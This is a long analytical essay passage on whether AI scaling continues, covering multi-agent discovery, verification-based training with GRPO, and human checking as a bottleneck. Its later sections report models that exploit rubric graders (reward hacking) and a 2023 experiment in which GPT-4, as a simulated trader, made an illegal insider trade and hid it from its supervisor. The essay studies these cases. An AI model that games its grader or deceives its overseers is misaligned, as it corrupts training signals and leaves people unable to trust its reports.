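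The net metaphor is better for explaining why models fail unpredictably than for establishing what they can never do. A finer mesh catches more, and we can't tell from the metaphor whether the remaining holes are trivial or include every important discovery. A model can also build a new concept in its written reasoning without any change to its weights, much as a mathematician can define a new object on paper. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems, which makes it hard to maintain that recombination yields only minor results, whatever we call the ideas in those proofs.

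### A million copies

Running a million copies of a model may not produce an idea that one copy lacks. Naam thinks large groups of agents mainly add speed, and argues that the gains on harder problems shrink extremely fast as more agents are added, and may stop altogether.

The arithmetic supports his view when agents work separately. If each agent solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k agents solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a hundred agents, that chance is 63% if p is 1%, but only 0.01% if p is one in a million. If p is zero, adding agents doesn't help. Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

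Naam compared experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. When extrapolated to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experiments suggest, though he says he would like more experimental data. He also points out that OpenAI's use of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) grew 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold.

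Agents that share their discoveries do better than the formula implies. Suppose a problem has three steps and an agent has a 10% chance of solving each one. One agent working alone solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 33 separate agents solves it about 3% of the time. If the 33 share each step once one of them solves it, they have a 97% chance of solving each step and a 91% chance of solving the whole problem.

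In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents communicate through a shared folder while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A team did as well as about four times as many separate agents, and this advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. In another test, four agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution and 3,160 for the best agent working alone.

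This is the best evidence against Naam's view, but separate agents sometimes did better than teams when computing power was short or when there was no clear measure of progress, presumably because a team can't build on a breakthrough it doesn't recognise. Even the largest teams in the chart of results, with 33 members, solved only about 8% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks, which is far from a million agents producing new science.

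In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) are more hopeful. They note that major transitions in life on Earth, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social, and expect that societies of agents may exceed any one model in the same way. But a million copies of one model share its blind spots, unlike people who have lived different lives. As with the chess players, pooling works much better when the members make different mistakes.

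Limits on parallel work also affect whether AI can speed up its own improvement. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a condition to the usual account of that feedback loop: how quickly new technology raises the limit on how much research can usefully run at once. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his site, wasn't sure how much this mattered while the underlying models kept improving steadily. His doubt is reasonable because better copies raise p, which helps far more on a hard problem than adding copies does.

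### The Stanford panel's evidence

The 2026 AI100 report is an authoritative recent statement that scaling is meeting limits. According to Constantin, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

The panel's grounds, scarce data and costly computing power, concern what goes into the models. They are reasons to expect slower progress from the old approach, which is different from finding that the models' improvement has slowed. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows accuracy on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, close to the human score of 72.35%.

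The panel also did not forecast a plateau. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase of progress. Its last takeaway is that, if the current pace holds, the next five years will surprise people as much as the last five did (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin's headline, that scaling is "running out of road", suggests a bleaker outlook than the panel's.

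The panel also found that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. This may matter more than the panel's other remarks, because if investors lost patience, scaling could stop while it was still producing better models.

### A forecast from 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that the scaling trend could end without notice. Chip makers stopped raising processor clock speeds in the 2000s because further increases cost too much and brought too little benefit, and nothing in the earlier trend had shown that this was coming. They wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

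They calculated that transcribing all 150 billion minutes of video on YouTube would yield much less text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train Llama 3. They also expected developers to keep increasing training compute, and named programming as a field where something like AlphaZero's self-improvement might be valuable. They were right about data. Within months the large labs reported disappointing results from bigger pretraining runs, and the AI100 panel made the same complaint two years later.

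They underestimated how much would follow from that exception. They expected few fields to gain much from such methods, but mathematics and programming were two of them, and models that program well now help to build their successors. They saw chief executives playing down their predictions about AGI as a possible sign of fading progress, but progress sped up that year. They also leaned towards the view that models can do little beyond what their training data covers, which is much harder to defend now that models solve 94% of FrontierMath.

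The forecast about AGI itself still stands in a sense, because no system meets one definition they gave: AI that can do any economically valuable job as effectively as any human. But the forecast hasn't been tested as they intended, because developers changed their methods before pretraining alone could succeed or fail.

### What "alone" rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor were very probably right if "scaling alone" means enlarging the network and its training text while changing nothing else, and few people now defend the opposite view. But if it means spending more computing power on language models by whatever methods work best, the record since 2024 favours the optimists. LeCun's "just by scaling" is ambiguous in the same way. One side can therefore say that scaling fell short and needed help from other methods, while the other can look at the same history and say that scaling worked.

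The effects of large-scale pretraining and of newer methods are hard to separate because the newer methods depended on pretraining. Reinforcement learning can reward only successful attempts, and a network with random parameters would produce a working program only by luck. Large-scale pretraining produced models that succeed often enough for trial and error to begin. Similarly, longer reasoning helps only a model that can already reason a little.

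The forecasts depend on how large a change the remaining skills require. Another stage of training on top of a language model would be consistent with the optimists' account, but the critics would be largely right if the model had to be replaced with LeCun's architecture or combined with Cao's symbolic system. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

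## The case that models become superhuman only where answers can be checked automatically

Most of the optimists' evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check a model's answers. Some researchers think this is why progress in these fields has been so fast. They expect models to surpass the best people at such work within a few years while remaining much less impressive elsewhere.

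Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had often been surprised to hear leading industry researchers say that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) suggests that they are reacting to the models' enormous improvement at engineering. He agrees with them about the engineering, and thinks that within a few years models will be superhuman at running training across large numbers of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but writes that "it will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

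### What Lambert expects

Engineers can measure much of the work of training and running a model with a single number, such as how many tokens each chip processes per second or how much an answer costs. An agent can change the code, keep the change if the number improves, and try again. Lambert expects agents to make running models nearly as efficient as the chips allow. He even finds it reasonable to expect agents to automate some pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model.

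That is a large part of what the AI Futures Project forecasts. Lambert disagrees with the project about what happens next, for reasons he gave in March in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. An agent can lower one number, such as the loss, but that doesn't necessarily make the model more useful to people. The best researchers get many ideas to work together while watching many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge of training a model well after pretraining is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

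He also uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to argue that adding agents will bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose engineering takes 80% of the time on a research project and deciding what to try takes the other 20%. If agents cut the engineering time to nothing, the project takes a fifth as long. Better engineering agents can't improve on that, because all the remaining time goes on deciding what to try.

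METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about four weeks after Lambert's October essay, supports part of this. It found that AI couldn't yet contribute highly significant work of its own to the most important parts of training. But Lambert had also predicted in March that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and METR's estimate that the pace has roughly doubled fits poorly with that prediction. The doubling could still be a one-time gain from automating the engineering, in which case the pace should stop rising once agents do most of that work.

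### The easier to check, the easier to train

The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the underlying idea in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

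Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. People agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the answer's real quality, and answers are easy to rank. Nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four, Wei notes, because a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. If he is right, benchmarks are a biased sample of human work, and rapid progress on them is weaker evidence of progress on other work than it seems.

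Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He wrote that the best way to predict whether computers would take over a task in the 1980s was to ask whether someone could specify it as a set of rules, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argued, the test is whether someone can verify the result, because a model can then practise the task. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expected models to surpass top experts at some verifiable tasks, and to lag on creative and strategic work and on work that depends on context and common sense.

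Some tasks are easy to check but hard to practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of computer use. It is easy to tell whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, yet models have improved at computer use more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour, and Patel expects much faster progress once models can build good ones themselves. The steep rise in scores on OSWorld fits his explanation, because that test runs on desktop copies that developers can reset.

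### How the training works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method of reinforcement learning with automatic checking. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025).

The model first writes a group of different answers to the same question. A checking program then gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Next, the training software compares each reward with the group's average:

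score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Finally, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely (*COPO*, 2025). The version in *DAPO* (2025) also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference version.

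Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The table gives the scores for other results.

| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
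| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the model. If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so *RePO* (2025) warns that questions that are much too easy or too hard waste computing power. When a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and the tasks must get harder as it improves.

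In this simple form, every word of an answer gets the same score, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning scores as high as a sound argument. The method has still been very productive, and *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described training of this general kind as the major new stage of that year. Models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches, though nobody had taught them to. Researchers disagree about how much of this behavior was new and how much the models could already do occasionally.

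### Turning volume into ability

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts will be right 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 will be right more than 99% of the time. On average, those 500 attempts contain five right answers and 495 wrong ones. With a perfect checker to find the right ones, the system almost always succeeds. Without a checker, a user who picks an answer at random is right 1% of the time, the same as if the model had tried once. Taking the most common answer, as the chess model did, helps only if that answer is right.

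An imperfect checker gives a result in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 500 attempts, it accepts about five right answers and 25 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 17% of the time. Making 5,000 attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because the accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to the right ones. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 91% of the time. For difficult problems, a better checker can therefore help more than much more computing power.

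Training the model on the successes from many attempts can then improve the model itself, provided that the checker is good. If the model's chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 10%, it needs 44 attempts instead of about 460 for a 99% chance of at least one success. Developers can use the computation this saves on harder problems.

Wei's main example of guessing and checking is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to a single problem, such as fitting 11 identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. It doesn't matter here if the system is good only at the problem it practised on, which researchers normally worry about, because a solution to that one unsolved problem may be all that anybody wants.

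*Rethinking verifiability* notes that developers sometimes have a checker that users lack. Someone who asks for a program can run tests on the result. In competition mathematics, developers can train a model with an answer key, but a user with a new problem has no key. That user benefits from the training but has no automatic way to pick a correct answer from 500 attempts. People may therefore have to check answers by hand even when the model's ability came entirely from automatic checking.

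### Five kinds of work

In mathematics, this view predicts that models will prove theorems that no person could, because software can check proofs quickly and reliably. The famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026 fit the prediction. It is less clear that models will be as good at deciding which theorems are worth proving, or at inventing definitions that mathematicians still use fifty years later.

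If this view is right, models should also become superhuman at making a program faster or getting it to pass its tests, but improve more slowly at writing code that other people are glad to maintain. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of how well models fix real software.

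A program can check that a case cited in a legal brief exists and is quoted accurately, so models should improve quickly at legal research. But Patel gives winning in court as an example of a skill whose feedback may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun a trial many times to find out which argument persuaded the judge.

Management has the same problem, and Reed adds that models have little record of managers' work to learn from. Programmers have left vast amounts of code, but for most other work the training text contains mainly descriptions and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Anthropic's Claude writes compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

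Choosing a research direction should be among the last skills to become superhuman, because it can take years to learn whether the choice was good. Lambert does expect models to find many connections between scientific fields whose specialists rarely talk to each other. He thinks little separates a new era of discovery, with cures for most cancers, from a faster version of the progress science was already making.

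In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are as well as how easy they are to check. Agents can already handle a routine bug fix alone. When writing a new algorithm, they can use tests to correct their work, but someone has to specify what the algorithm should do. Frontier research and product strategy are hardest because people must both decide what they want and judge whether they got it.

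### Checkability as a matter of degree

The main objection is that there is no sharp line between work that can be checked and work that can't. Karpathy himself said in a spring 2026 interview, transcribed as *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a panel of language models could probably judge writing reasonably well. He also thought that models' unevenness depends partly on what the labs choose to work on. For instance, he attributed much of the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had added to pretraining. A model may be weak at some kind of legal work simply because no lab has made the effort. (Karpathy joined Anthropic in May, as Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*, reported.)

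People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Thorough tests for a program take time to write, but they can then check any number of solutions. Better models also make tasks easier to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, spanning three years, on reproducing the same piece of research. The earliest models got so little right that there would have been nothing to mark, and the task would have looked uncheckable at the time.

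For work without a single right answer, developers can use a rubric, or scoring guide. A rubric for medical advice might give points for naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and explaining when to seek urgent help. Another model marks each item, and the total replaces the 1 or 0 in the formula above. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either method alone.

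But models can learn to exploit the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one grader and had a panel of three frontier models judge the results. With a weak grader, training scores rose a lot, but the gains didn't carry over to the panel's marks. The models had learned, for example, to get credit for a two-part requirement after meeting only part of it, and such exploitation grew as training went on. Stronger graders reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it. The rubrics were also at fault, since training on them made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is worse than the imperfect checker in the earlier arithmetic, because training pushes the model towards wrong answers that pass.

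Real outcomes are harder to game, but they arrive slowly. Patel imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, developers could train the underlying model to make the same predictions as the version that had the week's experience, which is called on-policy self-distillation. This technique doesn't need an automatic checker, but the model must have learned the right things during the week. Reed also thinks models will have to learn most skills through use in the real economy. He expects superintelligence to arrive later and less suddenly than people who imagine it emerging from a sealed data centre do. On his account, a lack of automatic checking delays superhuman ability in other fields but doesn't rule it out.

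The labs hope to avoid most of that delay. According to Patel, they are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem-solving skill that models can apply to politics or running a company. One of the questions in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, is how much gains on automatically graded work will spill over to other tasks. Reed doubts that they will spill over much. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, which says that each task takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one observed failure. If skills spread easily, he would not expect labs to need such piecemeal work. But a lab might pay for it even if skills spread fairly well, since a week of an engineer's time costs little compared with a training run.

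In a passage quoted in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, Dario Amodei told Patel that he was 90% sure of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining uncertainty, even over long periods, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR.

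## The case that human checking stays the limit however able models become

Even if labs solved the problem of training models on hard-to-check tasks, and built models better than any person at law, management and science, somebody would still have to decide which of the models' results to act on. Several economists and computer scientists expect this to limit what AI can usefully do however capable models become, because better models produce more work for people to judge. Some of them expect the limit to tighten as models improve.

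### Two costs that move apart

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give the argument a general form. They compare two costs for every task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the outcome becomes clear / expert's experience

Adding computing power lowers the first cost but not the second, which depends on experts' limited hours and on how long outcomes take to become clear. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever approved the result is responsible for it in the meantime. Experience lowers the second cost, since an expert can often foresee a bad outcome.

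Suppose a task costs $1,000 to automate and $1,000 to check. With ten times the computing power, automating it costs $100 and checking it still costs $1,000, so the total falls from $2,000 to $1,100. Another tenfold increase cuts the cost of automating it to $10, but the total falls only to $1,010, 99% of which is checking.

A firm has reason to automate a task when AI is cheaper than a person, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

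| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Finding a mathematical proof |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a corporate strategy that may take years to fail |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe in an old house |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Building trust with a hostile government |

The plumbing and diplomacy examples are not from the paper. As computing power grows, work like plumbing moves into the safe zone and work like diplomacy moves into the risky one. Catalini and colleagues give two historical examples of things people could make before they could check them: the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, and thalidomide, a drug that turned out to cause birth defects.

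Checking could also become more expensive. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and AI is taking over the tasks juniors used to practise on. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same. Experts who correct an AI's work also produce data that developers can use to automate more of the work.

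The evidence for this loss of experience is mixed. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% in relative terms after late 2022, but Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect. Office jobs that consist mostly of producing first drafts have grown more slowly since 2012, and that trend did not change after 2022. A shortage of experienced checkers would appear only when today's missing juniors would have become seniors, so nobody can test for it yet.

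The widening gap depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of checking doesn't depend on computing power. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools and simulated practice could lower that cost. They doubt AI can safely check AI, because the two may share blind spots. If more computing power could provide reliable checking, both costs would fall together and the argument would be much weaker.

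### Why a firm would skip the check

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep using AI even when they can't afford to check it. Suppose a check costs $100 and removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. On average it prevents $500 of harm, so a firm that would bear the whole loss would pay for it. But if customers and bystanders would bear 90% of the loss, the check saves the firm only $50 on average, and the firm makes more money by skipping it.

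Competition makes this worse. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked, they won't pay more for it, and careful sellers lose business to cheaper ones. Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make the firm bear more of the loss and give it a reason to check. They expect AI companies to compete on who can afford to guarantee results.

In this account, people's capacity to check AI output limits how much of it anyone can rely on, but not how much is produced, so a firm that stops checking isn't slowed down.

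### The share that people can check

Gan separates execution, which means producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is correct and fit for use. Cheaper execution increases the number of things to evaluate. The share that gets checked is

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of the checking that machines can do at any volume, such as running a program's tests. G is the number of outputs, κ (kappa) is the human time that the rest of the checking takes for each output, and V is the human time available. So κG is the human time needed, and V/(κG) is the fraction of it that the organisation has.

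Suppose a firm's AI system writes 100 reports a week. Machines can do 20% of the checking, and the rest takes people two hours a report, or 200 hours a week. The staff have only 100 hours, half of what they need, so the share of checking that gets done is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the system starts writing 200 reports a week, the staff have a quarter of the hours they need, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The unchecked work triples, from the equivalent of 40 reports a week to 120.

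The table starts from the same shortage of staff and varies the part that machines can do.

| Share of checking machines can do (m) | Checked now | Output doubles | Output rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row represents the mathematics discussed in the previous section, where a proof checker can check every proof, however many there are. The top rows are closer to strategy or medicine.

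Gan's formula doesn't account for which outputs people check or how bad the unchecked ones are. A manager who can pick out the riskiest 40% of reports may catch most of the serious errors. An organisation can also keep checking every output, but less carefully. This may have happened at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Gan found that papers there have still received about four reviews each since 2021, even as submissions grew, but since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident. The cause isn't clear from the figures, and the conference may instead have had to recruit less experienced reviewers as it grew.

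Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito (2026) calculates in *Flow-by-Flow* that when the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the capacity to review postpones overload by only 2.6 years. This applies mainly to institutions that anyone can send work to. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital whose doctors use AI to diagnose their own patients doesn't have this problem, because AI doesn't increase the number of patients.

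### Fewer errors that are harder to find

Naito argues that more accurate models may not reduce the harm from wrong decisions, even though they should make checking easier, because the number of decisions can rise along with accuracy. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications and wrongly approves 20 harmful products, an error rate of 2%. If AI triples the applications to 3,000 and better screening halves the error rate to 1%, the regulator wrongly approves 30 harmful products, a 50% increase.

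This is a calculation rather than a measurement, and it leaves out the benefits. The regulator may also approve about three times as many good products, and if these are medicines for fatal diseases, their benefit could easily outweigh the harm from ten more bad ones. Harm also falls if accuracy improves faster than volume grows. With three times as many applications, an error rate below a third of the old one would be enough. Naito limits the argument to fields where a mistake can do severe or irreversible damage, and where the absolute number of failures matters more than the rate.

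People who inspect things for faults also miss a larger share of them when faults are rare, according to research Naito cites. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and catches 90% of the errors, so ten get through. The model then improves and makes only ten errors per 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer, after weeks of seeing almost nothing wrong, now catches only half, five get through. A tenfold drop in the model's errors has only halved the number that reach the public. If output also triples, 15 get through, which is more than at the start. These catch rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the real size of the effect. An institution can measure it by adding known errors to the outputs and counting how many its reviewers find.

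### Decisions a model cannot guess

People also have to tell a model what they want. Liang calls the part of this work that a model can't do for them the novelty bottleneck. In a simplified form,

human effort = (ν + c) × E

where E is the number of decisions in a task and ν (nu) is the share of them that are new, meaning that the agent can't reliably infer what the person would choose. The remaining term, c, is the average effort per decision of checking the work, correcting it and dividing it up for the agent. If a project has 1,000 decisions, 10% of them are new, and c is 0.05, it takes 150 units of human effort. A project twice as large takes 300. A better agent that leaves only 1% of decisions new cuts the first figure to 60, but doubling the project still doubles the effort.

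A goal that seems to need only one decision can require more once work begins. Liang considers asking an agent to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. Most people would reject an app that is legally dubious or collapses after six months, but they may not think of these conditions until the agent proposes such an app. Longer projects bring up more such conditions.

Liang admits that the proportional relationship is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from the assumptions. The assumption most likely to fail is that an agent learns nothing about its user during a task. If the agent did learn, new decisions would become rarer, and human effort could grow much more slowly than the task. Sutskever and Patel both expect models to learn on the job eventually.

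Even if checking grows in proportion to the work, the human effort needed for a given job can also fall quickly. Liang points out that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error between human checks below 20%, somebody has to check its work about every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, that becomes about every 223 steps, so the same project needs a tenth as many checks. Twice the work still takes twice the checking, but that gives little reason to expect checking to remain a large part of the job.

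### Delegation and progress

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). Some readers took the accompanying chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that delegating a task is different from automating it, automating tasks is different from automating the whole process, and none of these is the same as faster progress.

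If a researcher asks an agent to run an experiment and then spends the afternoon working out whether to believe the result, the task has been delegated but not automated. Even if a lab automated every task it could describe, some work would remain between the tasks, such as noticing that two results conflict or that a project no longer makes sense. Narayanan expects people to do this work, which is essential but hard to formalise. He predicts that even automating all the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden break.

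Narayanan also points to a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Researchers can see at once that they are producing more, but progress becomes clear only later, so they may optimise for output rather than progress.

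METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against Narayanan's argument, at least for one company. He could answer that benchmark scores are the kind of visible output he warns about. But Anthropic's researchers are trying to produce better models, so it would be odd not to count better models as progress. His argument is more persuasive for science in general, where nobody has a comparable score. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could cause a discontinuity.

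### What happened in software

Software is a hard test for the view that people remain the limit, because coding agents are very capable, programmers have adopted them quickly, tests can do part of the checking, and few regulations restrict their use. If people are still the limit in software, they probably are in other fields too.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, up from eight times in the second quarter. These figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The rise is far larger than the doubling METR found in the models' rate of improvement. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to show that lines of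 code are a poor guide to results.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happens to the extra code developers write with AI tools. They compared several generations of these tools, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. MIT Sloan reports the increase at each stage: up to 180% in coding activity, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The number of lines of code rose about eightfold. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

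Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a simple version of the standard formula, where AI and human effort start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, multiplying AI effort by eight raises output by about 26%, and multiplying it by a million raises output by hardly any more.

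In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the bottlenecks in software engineering. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has shortened the building stage. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If agents cut that time to nothing and changed nothing else, developers at the low end would work 1.1 times as fast, and those at the high end about 2.6 times as fast.

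Supervising agents also takes effort. The programmer Simon Willison says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. In SWE-chat, a dataset of programmers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what users saved. When users let the agent write code unsupervised, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working without AI. The programmers volunteered for the dataset, so they may not be typical.

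All this fits the view that people are the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that checking is what slows them down. Teams may be slow to release software because they can't decide what to build, or because customers don't want more of it. The flat app usage suggests that weak demand is at least part of the explanation, which better checking wouldn't fix.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Liang cites a METR trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, though they believed they were 20% faster. METR tried a follow-up in 2026, but the results were unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. Demirer and colleagues published in May, before the autumn's coding agents came out, so the 30% figure may already be too low.

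### When the checker is weaker than the model

The main reply is that human checking stops helping once the model is better than the people checking it. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time, both when judging an answer and when writing one. The reviewer checks 1,000 answers from a model and rewrites each one that seems wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors after review |
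|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 46 |
| 99% | 10 | 12 |

With the weaker model, the review removes more than three-quarters of the errors. With the stronger model, the reviewer catches nine of the ten errors but also rejects 99 correct answers. Rewriting all 108 rejected answers introduces about 11 new mistakes, so the review takes many hours and makes the results slightly worse.

The reply is much weaker where judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, people can often follow a proof they could never have found. If the same reviewer could judge answers with 99% accuracy, the review would cut the stronger model's errors from ten to about two. So people would first stop being useful as checkers in work that is hard to check, where Catalini and colleagues already see the greatest danger.

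Naito answers that in high-risk fields, even a model that makes mistakes less often than people may cause too many failures in total. This is a good reason to limit how much work an institution accepts, but not to keep a human reviewer who no longer catches anything.

A better defence is that knowing an answer is accurate doesn't tell us whether it is what the user wanted, or who is responsible for it. But taking responsibility doesn't always require inspection, since an insurer can cover a million outputs without reading them if it knows how often they fail. Corporate strategies and long-term side effects are harder to insure because the losses arrive too late for the insurer to use them in setting the price.

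The reply also assumes that errors are accidental. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated market, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. High average accuracy would offer little reassurance about a system that behaves this way when the stakes are high. A weaker checker might well miss the deception, which is a reason to restrict the system rather than trust it.

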